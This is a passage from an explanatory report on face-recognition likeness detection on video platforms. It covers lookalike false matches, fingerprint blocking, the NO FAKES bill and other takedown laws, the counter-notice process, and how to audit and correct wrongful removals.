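Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each clue adds something the earlier ones didn't. The 0.1% figure describes strangers' videos in general, but the calculation needs the figure for strangers the software has already flagged, who look like the enrolled person. Some of them know about the resemblance, and a cook might title a video "Everyone says I look like her" and add the singer's name to attract viewers. If 5% of the flagged strangers' titles name the enrolled person, the likelihood ratio drops from 600 to 12 and the odds drop from 115:1 to about 2.3:1.

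A second face matcher may add much less evidence than its error rates suggest. Suppose it accepts 95% of true matches and 1 in 1,000 strangers chosen at random, just like the first. If the two matchers' errors were independent, a second match would multiply the odds by 950 again, raising them from 0.19:1 to about 180:1. But if the second matcher also accepts half of the strangers who fooled the first, which is plausible because both respond to facial resemblance, its match multiplies the odds by only 1.9, to 0.36:1. A voice match should add more, since a stranger who looks like the singer will seldom sound like her too.

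People's judgements overlap with the software's in the same way. In the line-up experiment, a student's choice of the suspect's photograph had a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 when the wrong man came from the smallest gallery, but only 2.7 when he came from the largest. These numbers support Indiana's ban on line-ups based on a face recognition match alone. A detective should have some other reason to suspect a man, such as a phone record that places him nearby, before asking a witness to identify him.

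A platform can test each clue the same way, by asking whether it would still be there if the flagged person were a lookalike. An account opened yesterday, an advertisement for a fake investment scheme and a provenance mark all provide evidence that a lookalike's ordinary cooking video wouldn't.

### Blocking a file and searching for a face

When staff have confirmed that a video is an unauthorised AI depiction, the platform can compute a digital fingerprint of the file and block later copies. Fingerprint matching checks whether an upload is the same recording, whereas a face search checks whether it shows the same person.

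The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. Suppose the invented platform compares 10 million uploads a day with a list of a million blocked files. That is 10 trillion comparisons, as many as its face search makes. At an FMR of 1 in a billion, the face search wrongly matches about 9,950 strangers. With a standard 256-bit hash, the chance of even one accidental match is far below one in a trillion trillion.

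Anyone can defeat an exact hash by trimming a second off the clip or compressing it again. Platforms can instead use perceptual fingerprints, which record what the picture looks like and so survive compression and small edits. These catch more copies, but they can also match a news report that includes ten seconds of the fake, or a video that analyzes it frame by frame. Both use the same footage for a different purpose, which a fingerprint can't detect.

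Fingerprint matching also repeats any mistake the reviewer made. If the blocked file was the cook's real video, the system will block her friends' reposts of it too. Blocking therefore sits above removal on the ladder, even though the matching itself is almost free of error. A cautious platform would block exact copies at once, send perceptual matches to a reviewer, and never treat a confirmed fake of the singer as a reason to block other videos of her face.

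### What the NO FAKES bill would ask for

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the bill that would matter most to American platforms, sets a lower standard of evidence for removal than this ladder, although its definition of what they must remove is fairly narrow. The text that the Senate Judiciary Committee reported in June defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or likeness. It counts only if the person didn't actually perform or appear in the recording, or if somebody materially altered the "fundamental character" of the performance. A real video blog by a plumber who looks like an actor therefore isn't a replica of the actor, and brightening a real interview wouldn't make it a replica.

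A person starts the removal process by sending a signed notice to the platform's registered agent. The notice must identify the person and the material, give the material's location and contact details, and include a statement of good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that the exclusions for speech don't apply. Anyone acting on the person's behalf must swear that they have the authority to do so. The notice needn't include a photograph, an original recording or any other proof. The platform keeps its protection from liability if it takes the material down "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The uploader can send a counter-notice.

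A platform that hosts users' videos can be liable only if it has received such a notice or a court order, or has deliberately avoided receiving one. A face match in its own system does not count as notice. Under the bill, voluntarily using a removal tool does not alone give a platform actual knowledge of a violation, and platforms have no general duty to monitor uploads. The invented platform could therefore produce 59,350 flags a day without becoming liable for any of them. Ordinary uploaders are liable only if they know the material is an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoid knowing.

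The exclusions cover news, public affairs and sports reporting in which the replica is relevant to the subject. They also cover documentary or biographical works, including partly fictional ones, unless they create a false impression that the person took part. Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody "consistent with the public interest" are excluded too, as are fleeting or negligible uses. None of the exclusions applies to sexually explicit material. An AI label is no defence, which fits YouTube's position that disclosure isn't permission.

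Consent must also meet formal requirements. A living adult's licence must be in writing, be signed by that person, describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms and last no more than ten years, unless a collective bargaining agreement covers it. Under this rule, a platform's list of accounts that may use a singer's likeness would be useful evidence but not a licence.

For invented faces, the bill protects a purely coincidental resemblance only if the real person has no public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value. It would protect the AI-made detective who happens to look like a schoolteacher, but not one who happens to look like a film star. A disclaimer that any resemblance is accidental doesn't count as evidence. The protection is also only a defence against a lawsuit, so the film star could still send a notice, and the series could come down before any lawsuit.

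The fingerprint duty is narrower than critics suggest. After a notice, a site that mainly hosts users' uploads must also remove copies that match the reported material's fingerprint, but only if they were uploaded after the site processed the notice. The fingerprint must make it "effectively certain" that the system won't confuse one piece of material with another. An exact hash would meet that definition but a face search could not, so a platform could comply without enrolling anyone's face in a search database.

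The bill requires far too little evidence for the most serious action, revealing who uploaded a video. Anyone who has sent a notice can ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the uploader. The request must include a copy of the notice and a sworn declaration that the sender wants the name only to protect rights under the bill. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena. No judge considers whether the video is an AI depiction or shows a lookalike, so the cook could lose her anonymity on the same evidence that took down her video.

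The bill isn't law. According to Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, the committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, although some senators were worried about lawful speech, and the matching House committee had not yet taken it up. On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, blocked it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he was concerned about AI images like those President Trump shares and about satire from sites like The Onion. Unless both houses pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

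### What other rules ask for

Two laws already in force make different choices about evidence and speed.

| Rule | What it covers | What starts the duty | Deadline | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (US bill) | Realistic replicas of anyone, sexual or not | A signed notice of a good-faith belief | As soon as feasible | Later uploads that match the fingerprint |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Intimate images, real or AI-made, that somebody published without consent | A signed request from the person or a representative | 48 hours | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
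| Digital Services Act (EU) | Anything illegal under EU or national law | A notice that explains why the content is illegal | Prompt action, with no fixed number of hours | No general duty to search |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in 2025, and since May 2026 platforms have had 48 hours to remove intimate images reported under it. A short deadline is easier to defend under this law because platforms have less to check. The law covers both real and AI-made intimate images, so a platform doesn't need to determine whether AI made the picture, which it can't do reliably, and it rarely has to consider parody. It still has to decide whether the image shows the person who is complaining, so an adult performer who looks like a celebrity could have a lawful video removed.

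The EU's Digital Services Act requires more from a notice. A notice gives a platform knowledge of illegal content only if a careful provider could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. "This is my face" might be enough for a scam advertisement, but hardly for a disputed sketch about a politician. The platform must tell the uploader why it removed a video or made it less visible. It can penalise an account only after a warning, and only if the user frequently posts manifestly illegal content. A similar penalty applies to people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices.

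In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding a specific right to the country's copyright law. Like the NO FAKES bill, it would protect both performers and ordinary people from realistic digital imitations they haven't agreed to, and would leave room for parody and satire. A platform would therefore face the same four questions about a flagged video under either law.

The EU's highest court has come closest to ruling on what automatic blocking requires. In April 2022 it rejected Poland's challenge to the copyright rules that lead large platforms to filter uploads, but it set strict limits on them. A filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would violate freedom of expression, and platforms can't be required to block material if they would first have to assess its legality independently. The ruling doesn't settle the rules for faces, but its reasoning applies easily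 to them. If the invented platform blocked every face match, it would stop 57,450 videos a day that are not AI depictions of anyone enrolled. Blocking exact copies of a file that staff have already judged would come much closer to the court's standard.

### The case for fast removal

Cruz argued for speed when he promoted the TAKE IT DOWN bill. In a speech in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024), he described a girl whose classmate used AI to turn her picture into a sexual image and shared it with the school. She spent a week begging her parents not to send her back, and they reported the images to the social media company without success. Most of the harm in such a case comes in the first days, so a careful decision a month later would do little to help her.

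Supporters of the NO FAKES bill extend the argument to everyone. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office, gives the example of "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI copies of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices, which drew hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming services took it down. Voice actors argue that their voices are their livelihood. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the recording industry, RAINN (an organisation that supports victims of sexual violence), YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI all endorse the bill.

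Another of the sponsors' examples comes from Maryland, where the athletic director of a Baltimore high school allegedly used AI to make a recording in which the principal seemed to make racist remarks. The principal needed help quickly. But on the first day, a principal who had really made such remarks could have sent the platform the same notice, and a moderator probably could not have told the two cases apart by listening to the recording. Fast action and the evidence that takes longest to collect both matter most in cases like this one.

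### The case that fast removal removes too much

Critics of the bill expect platforms to delete whatever anyone complains about. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), written for the digital rights group EFF, calls the bill another layer of internet censorship. *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* (Inserra, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, makes the argument in the most detail. Inserra argues that platforms will receive too many notices to review properly and will comply blindly to avoid the penalties for ignoring a valid one.

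The damages in the NO FAKES Act give platforms a financial reason to remove lawful videos. A platform that has made a good-faith effort to comply owes at least $25,000 for each work it wrongly leaves up, and one that hasn't can owe up to $750,000. The bill sets no damages for taking down a lawful video after somebody else's notice. If a cook's video earns the platform $5, keeping it up makes financial sense only if the chance that the notice is right is below about 1 in 5,000. *The Real Costs of the NO FAKES Act* (2025), by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, estimates that reviewing each notice takes 15 to 30 minutes of staff time and costs $9 to $30, which is more than the video earns.

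One clause weakens this incentive in lookalike cases. If a platform with a registered agent reasonably believes that the material isn't a digital replica, it owes only actual damages if it's wrong. That would cover a platform that looked at the cook's older videos and concluded that she was a real person with her own face. It wouldn't cover a platform that accepted a sketch was AI-made but believed it was satire, even though that decision needs more judgement.

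Some of the critics' other points are overstated. CCIA calculates that 1,334 uploads could lead to more than $1 billion in damages, but this assumes that the platform made no good-faith effort to comply and owes the $750,000 maximum for every upload. At $25,000 each, the total would be about $33 million, and a platform that removed the videos when notified would owe nothing. Inserra writes that platforms would have to find "all other current and future content containing that replica", but the fingerprint duty covers only later uploads of matching material.

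CCIA also estimates that a start-up with 10 million files and a million new uploads a month would spend $1.64 million in the first year. Of that, $500,000 is for fingerprinting old files, which the bill's current text doesn't require. Another $540,000 is for handling notices, assuming that one upload in 200 draws one. If only 1 in 5,000 did, the same as the rate of fakes on the invented platform, handling notices would cost about $22,000 a year. The remaining $600,000 is for a commercial fingerprinting service. A start-up could avoid most of that by using exact hashes, but its users could then easily evade the block. CCIA's argument that fixed costs favour big companies is stronger. YouTube and TikTok already have the staff and the software, so their support for the bill is little evidence of what it would cost a small forum.

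The share of notices that would be wrong is uncertain. Inserra cites studies of the American copyright system, which the bill borrows from. Their estimates of the share of false or improper reports range from 5% to 70%. CCIA mentions a company that received abusive requests for more than 6% of the videos people asked it to remove through a public form in 2024. Inserra also notes that, by Google's own data, about half of the requests it receives under Europe's "right to be forgotten" are improper. So people ask for many things they aren't entitled to, but Google has also kept refusing about half of the requests despite its legal duty to remove things.

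Supporters can point to the penalty for false notices, which is at least $25,000 for each notice that knowingly misrepresents a claim. Failing to consider in good faith whether the replica is unauthorised or whether an exclusion applies counts as knowing misrepresentation. An agent who forwarded the invented platform's whole daily list without watching the videos would risk a large penalty. Inserra replies that penalties haven't stopped abuse of the copyright system, though copyright penalties have no fixed minimum. The larger problem is that few cooks will sue, which is the only way to collect the money.

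The exclusion for satire may not protect uploaders much either, because people who dislike a video will say that it isn't satire. When the committee debated the bill, Senator Peter Welch argued that the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking a Vermont congresswoman, because the advertisement "was not satire". Political criticism can be lawful without being satire, but a platform facing $25,000 in damages is unlikely to argue that on an uploader's behalf.

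Much of this disagreement comes from treating how quickly to act and whether to make the action permanent as one choice. A platform could hide a reported sexual image within hours on a signed notice alone, because waiting does so much harm, and have a person decide within two days whether it stays down. It could handle a scam advertisement the same way. It could leave up a sketch about a senator, with a label, while staff review the complaint, since a few more hours of mockery do the senator little harm. The NO FAKES bill sets the same speed for all three cases.

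## What wrongly matched people face, and how errors are put right

Some of the videos a platform removes will show people who were just filming themselves, however quickly it acts on complaints. On the invented platform, staff wrongly approve the removal of 10 to 105 strangers' videos a day, depending on how carefully enrolled people check their lists. That is about 3,700 to 38,000 a year.

If a plumber who looks like an enrolled film actor posts three videos a week, and the software matches him every time, it adds 156 videos a year to the actor's list. The actor, or an assistant who has never met the plumber, can complain about any of them.

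### What the uploader learns

If the actor files a privacy complaint, YouTube may email the plumber and, at its discretion, give him time to edit the video with its trimming and blurring tools. If he deletes the video, YouTube closes the complaint. Otherwise its staff review it. The email won't include the actor's name, because YouTube promises complainants that it will give the uploader only the video's address and the times at which their personal information appears.

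So the plumber is told that somebody's likeness appears throughout a video in which he is the only person. He doesn't know whom he resembles, so he can't explain the mistake, and the editing tools would only let him blur his own face. Making the video private doesn't count as a fix. If YouTube removes it, the guidelines tell him not to upload another version "featuring the same people" and warn that YouTube suspends accounts that violate people's privacy. Following that advice would stop him from filming himself, though it is sensible for somebody who filmed a neighbour without asking. The guidelines describe no appeal.

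The actor could instead file a likeness claim, which is better for the plumber. The plumber gets an email, and according to Rijo the video's details page will show who filed the claim and whose likeness the system detected. His only options are then to dispute the claim on the ground that the actor doesn't appear, or to leave it in place. Hiding the video doesn't help, because claims also apply to private and unlisted uploads.

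YouTube's August announcement didn't give a time limit for reviewing disputes, or say whether a person reviews each one or how many succeed. The rules are clearer for ordinary removals under YouTube's Community Guidelines, where uploaders have 30 days to appeal and a person reviews the appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Some creators doubt that a person always does so, and in November 2025 they reported rejections that arrived within minutes.

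### Proving that your face is your own

A lookalike has to prove that somebody else is not in the video, and the usual paperwork doesn't help. Vimeo's *If I make a privacy complaint do you share my information* explains that the site tells uploaders to remove the video or send evidence of permission, such as a signed consent. A plumber who looks like an actor has no consent from the actor because he never needed it.

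An identity document would prove the plumber's name, but because he looks like the actor, a reviewer would still have to decide whether the face in the video is his. A face scan would be stronger evidence, since the video would probably match the plumber's template more closely than the actor's. On YouTube, he would put his own face on record by enrolling in likeness detection. YouTube keeps the selfie video, his legal name and his template for up to three years after he last signs in, unless he turns the feature off. YouTube doesn't describe enrolment as a way to stop matches with somebody else.

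Older videos are better evidence than an identity document or a scan, and checking them doesn't intrude on the plumber's privacy. If his channel goes back six years and shows the same face, voice and van throughout, a reviewer can settle the question in a few minutes, because the earliest videos date from before anybody could easily generate a realistic one. The original recording from his phone would also help. A platform should ask for a document or scan only if this evidence isn't enough, and delete it after the decision.

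A false match is hard to put right when the lookalike has only just opened her channel, because she has no history and an impersonator's channel would also be a new account with a famous face. She may have to choose between a face scan and losing the video. The platform should at least let her do the scan on a live call that it doesn't record.

### What a wrongful block costs

Suppose the actor's agent claims each of the plumber's videos on the day he posts it, and each dispute takes ten days. At any moment about four of his videos are offline. If writing a dispute takes half an hour, he spends 78 hours a year on them. If a typical video earns 60% of its income in its first ten days, he loses 60% of his income from videos even though he wins every dispute.

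Copyright claims usually have milder consequences. The claimant can leave the video up and collect its advertising money, and TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that claimants chose this for more than 90% of the claims made that year by Content ID, YouTube's copyright-matching system. Since June 2026, YouTube has also shown creators when it is holding the earnings from a disputed copyright claim until the review ends. A blocked video like the plumber's earns nothing, so YouTube has no earnings to hold.

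### The counter-notice in the NO FAKES bill

Under the NO FAKES bill, an uploader could contest a removal by sending the platform a counter-notice. This is new. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, by a law firm, explains that earlier drafts gave uploaders no formal way to object, which open-internet groups criticised. The U.S. Senate's text asks much more of the uploader than of the person who complained:

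| | Notice | Counter-notice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | On paper or electronic | On paper, in front of a notary |
| Statement under penalty of perjury | Only an agent, about their authority to act | The uploader, about the mistake itself |
| Contact details | Enough for the platform to reach the sender | Enough for the platform and the complainant to reach the uploader |
| Courts | Nothing | Uploader accepts a federal court's jurisdiction and agrees to accept legal papers |
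| Penalty if knowingly false | $25,000, or actual damages plus legal costs if higher | The same |
| Result | Removal as soon as feasible | Platform may restore the video after at least 14 days |

Under the bill, a platform that "opts to" restore the material must wait at least 14 days, but it could keep the plumber's video offline indefinitely even if nobody sues. Donaldson overstates this last step by summarising it as restoration if nobody sues within 14 days. If the actor does sue, the platform has to take a restored video down again.

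If the plumber posted three videos a week and each one received a notice, at least six would be offline at any time, and he might need 156 visits to a notary in a year. The platform would also have to send each counter-notice, with his address and telephone number, to the person who complained. A woman whose face caused the removal of a friend's wedding video couldn't send a counter-notice, because only the person who posted the video may do so.

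The equal penalties for false notices and false counter-notices give a lookalike little protection. An actor who sees a video of a plumber who looks like him, and knows he never filmed it, may honestly believe it is a fake. The penalty doesn't cover good-faith mistakes, so the actor would owe nothing and the plumber would recover nothing. The penalty for false counter-notices shouldn't worry the plumber, who knows he filmed himself. It is more likely to deter a satirist, who can't be sure a court will agree that a sketch is satire.

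### Complaints under EU law

In the European Union, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act already requires online platforms, except small companies, to let uploaders complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision to remove or restrict their content. Platforms must reverse a wrong decision without undue delay, and they can't use software alone to decide complaints. The actor can use the same system if the platform refuses his notice.

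This process is better for the plumber than the American bill's, because he needs no notary and doesn't have to send his address to a stranger. But the Act sets no fixed number of days for answering a complaint. If the platform rejects his complaint, he can go to a certified dispute body, which should normally decide within 90 days, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. He can also seek compensation for damage that a platform caused by breaking the Act, but a platform that mistook him for the actor and then handled his complaint properly may not have broken it.

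### Why few complaints don't mean few mistakes

A low appeal rate does not show that a platform's matches are accurate, because many wronged uploaders may never appeal. Suppose the invented platform removes 900 videos a day after complaints, and 105 of them show someone other than the person they were matched to, so 12% of the removals are wrong. If 5% of the wronged uploaders and 1% of the others appeal, the platform receives about 13 appeals a day. It could truthfully say that more than 98% of its removals go unchallenged. If it counted only successful appeals as mistakes, it would put its error rate at about 0.6%, a twentieth of the real one.

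Content ID gives real figures. In 2025 it made about 2.5 billion claims, and uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%. They won 67.42% of those disputes, which is about 8.7 million claims. How many claims were wrong depends on how many wrongly claimed uploaders bothered to object:

| Share of wrongly claimed uploaders who dispute | Wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
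| All of them | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| 1 in 10 | 87 million | 3.5% |
| 1 in 50 | 433 million | 17% |

The table counts every uploader win as a mistake by the claimant, which somewhat overstates the errors. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* explains that uploaders typically win because the claimant releases the claim or doesn't answer in time. Claimants have 30 days to respond, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, and some may have had a good claim but no time to defend it. In the other direction, uploaders who lost a dispute and then appealed won 75% of those appeals.

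Uploaders have several reasons not to dispute a match or press for a better system. The claimant reviews the dispute first, so the uploader must ask the claimant to admit a mistake. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* warns that repeated or malicious abuse of the process can bring penalties, and an uploader who appeals and loses risks a copyright strike. When YouTube published its first figures in 2021, EFF objected that users have neither the time nor the money to lobby for improvements, and can't protest by leaving because YouTube is "the only game in town".

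People also object more when they have more to lose. In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that copyright owners requested through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. A form request takes the video offline, whereas most Content ID claims only redirect the advertising money. A likeness claim adds no strike but also takes the video offline, so uploaders will probably dispute likeness claims more often than Content ID claims.

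The copyright figures don't show how accurate face matching is. A digital fingerprint seldom mistakes one recording for another, so most copyright disputes are presumably about who owns the material or whether the use was fair. The figures are more useful for showing how claimants behave. YouTube gives Content ID to only 7,626 approved rights holders and can withdraw it, but almost any adult can enrol in likeness detection. The public web form for copyright claims is similarly open, and YouTube found more than ten times as much attempted abuse there as in its other copyright tools. Likeness detection should attract less abuse than the form, because everyone who enrols has to prove who they are. An honest person can still mistake a video of a lookalike for a fake of themselves.

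Even an uploader who objects at every stage can lose. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media, describes an automated claim made in October 2026 against the musician Samantha Shokin's own recording of a Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. The claim came from a company that posts AI-generated music videos and sells a tool for filing takedowns. YouTube removed her video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. The company ignored her, but dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter. It said the video had received no views, when it had 125,000.

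No face matcher made that mistake, but an agency that forwarded every match on its clients' lists would be making much the same one. The plumber would then depend on the same kind of appeal. Shokin's case would appear in any appeal statistics as two failed appeals, which would make the claim look sound.

### Suspects, shoppers and drivers

Wrongful arrests are the most serious recorded errors in face recognition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after software matched him with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail and took two years to clear his name. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant,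 although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She couldn't pay her bills and lost her home.

Nine is a small number compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York police made with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it. Like a count of appeals, though, it includes only the cases that came to light, because suspects who never learn that software picked them out can't blame it.

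A platform can't jail anyone, and police usually start from a poor picture of an unknown person, so the rate of wrongful arrests is a poor guide to the rate of wrongful removals. But the cases show why it helps to look for evidence against a match before acting on it. The police could have checked whether Woodruff was pregnant without comparing faces, just as a moderator can check whether the plumber was posting the same kind of video six years ago.

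The pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran a system much closer to a likeness search. From 2012 to 2020 it compared shoppers' faces with a gallery of people it suspected of theft, so nearly everyone it checked was not in the gallery. Staff confronted people because of false matches, told some to leave, and searched an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, announced an order that barred Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years. The Federation of American Scientists notes that regulators found more false matches in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

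The Commission alleged that Rite Aid had never properly tested the system's accuracy and did not track its false matches. In one five-day period, the system matched shoppers with a single enrolled picture more than 900 times, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. No one would visit that many stores in five days, so counting the matches for each enrolled picture would have exposed the problem. If Rite Aid uses such a system again, the order requires it to tell people when it acts against them because of a match, and to answer their complaints in writing.

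The shoppers Rite Aid wrongly matched at least knew they had been accused, but they were accused in person and in public, which is worse than getting an email about a video. Rite Aid also chose poor pictures for its gallery, whereas a platform has good reference pictures of people who enrolled willingly, so Rite Aid's false match rate can't be used to estimate a platform's.

John Gass's case is the closest to the plumber's. In 2011 the Massachusetts motor registry revoked his driving licence because software that searched licence photographs for fraud had flagged him. He looked like another driver. By his own account, he needed ten days to prove his identity. The head of the registry said that clearing up the confusion was the driver's burden. Checking his records before sending the letter would have taken the registry far less effort than he had to spend.

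A lookalike may have to prove their identity repeatedly. Mark S. Zuckerberg, a bankruptcy lawyer in Indiana, sued Meta in 2025. He said that Facebook had disabled his business page five times in eight years because it took him for an impostor of Meta's founder, Mark E. Zuckerberg. Meta restored his account and admitted that disabling it was an error. The confusion came from his name rather than his face, but a lookalike can face the same problem: he could not change what triggered the suspensions, and proving who he was did not reliably prevent another one.

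### Auditing the system

An audit should find mistakes without waiting for victims to report them. It should start by searching the gallery for the faces of people the platform knows are not enrolled, such as volunteers it has recruited and checked. Any match is then false, so staff don't have to judge whether two faces belong to the same person, as they do when they sample ordinary flags.

Suppose 20,000 volunteers each supply five clips. At a false positive identification rate of 0.1%, the 100,000 searches should produce about 100 false matches. If each result depended entirely on the volunteer's face, those matches would come from about 20 people, and chance could easily make it 15 or 25. More volunteers would therefore improve the estimate more than extra clips from the same ones. The volunteers should resemble the platform's uploaders in age, sex and origin, because error rates differ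 between groups. They should also film on ordinary phones in ordinary rooms.

Staff should also take a random sample of removals, including those that nobody contested. If 12% of removals are wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 120 wrongful removals, give or take 10, whereas appeals cover only the few people who object. A specialist examiner who hasn't seen the first decision should review each case. The sample should also include some complaints that staff rejected, because checking only removals would encourage staff to leave fakes online.

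Counting false matches for each person in the reference database would catch the kind of problem Rite Aid missed. If a schoolteacher gets 150 false matches a year instead of the usual three or four, either a lookalike appears regularly in uploads or the reference picture is poor, and staff can find out which in an afternoon. Counting by uploader would also identify people like the plumber, whose uploads are repeatedly matched to someone else.

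The platform should publish its findings, including the number of errors by group, the median time to restore a video and the number of people it wrongly flagged more than once. Google could include these figures in the reports on YouTube's moderation that it already publishes twice a year under the Digital Services Act.

### Putting a mistake right

Once staff have cleared the plumber, the platform should make an exception for his channel, as it could for the cook, and leave his ordinary videos off the actor's list. It should also require an examiner to review any new complaint by the actor or his agents before blocking anything. The plumber's 156 flags a year would fall to one, or a few if the first reviewer got it wrong. If an AI-content detector flags a later video, a person should still review it.

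An exception tied to the plumber's channel won't help when a friend posts a video of him. To cover those videos, the platform would have to store his face template and compare it with uploads, so it should let him choose whether to allow this and promise to use the template for nothing else.

Deadlines should protect the uploader when staff are slow. Content ID claims expire if the claimant doesn't answer a dispute within 30 days. That is a good principle, but 30 days is too long for a video that finds most of its audience in its first week. When an uploader says the enrolled person doesn't appear, a platform could promise that a staff member will decide within 24 hours, and restore the video automatically if it misses the deadline. Sexual material and suspected scams should stay hidden until somebody has decided.

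This would be affordable. If half of the 105 wronged uploaders and a tenth of the other 795 disputed their removals, the invented platform would have about 130 disputes a day. Handling them at 15 minutes each would take four or five people.

When a platform restores a wrongly removed video, it should return the video to the same address with its comments and view count, and have the recommendation system treat it as a new upload so that it gets the early audience it missed. The platform should also lift any block on copies, cancel anything the removal added to the uploader's record, and tell the enrolled person why it reversed the decision.

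Compensation could cover the difference between what a wrongly removed video earned and what the uploader's recent videos usually earn. If the difference averaged $10, the invented platform would pay about $383,000 a year at the higher rate of mistakes. Because payments would depend on past earnings, people would gain little by arranging false complaints against their own videos. Compensation would also give managers a reason to care about lookalikes, whose wrongly removed videos otherwise cost the platform almost nothing.

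A wedding video earns no money, so this formula would give the couple no compensation. They would need the platform to restore the video while their guests still wanted to watch it, and to tell the friend who posted it that it had made a mistake.
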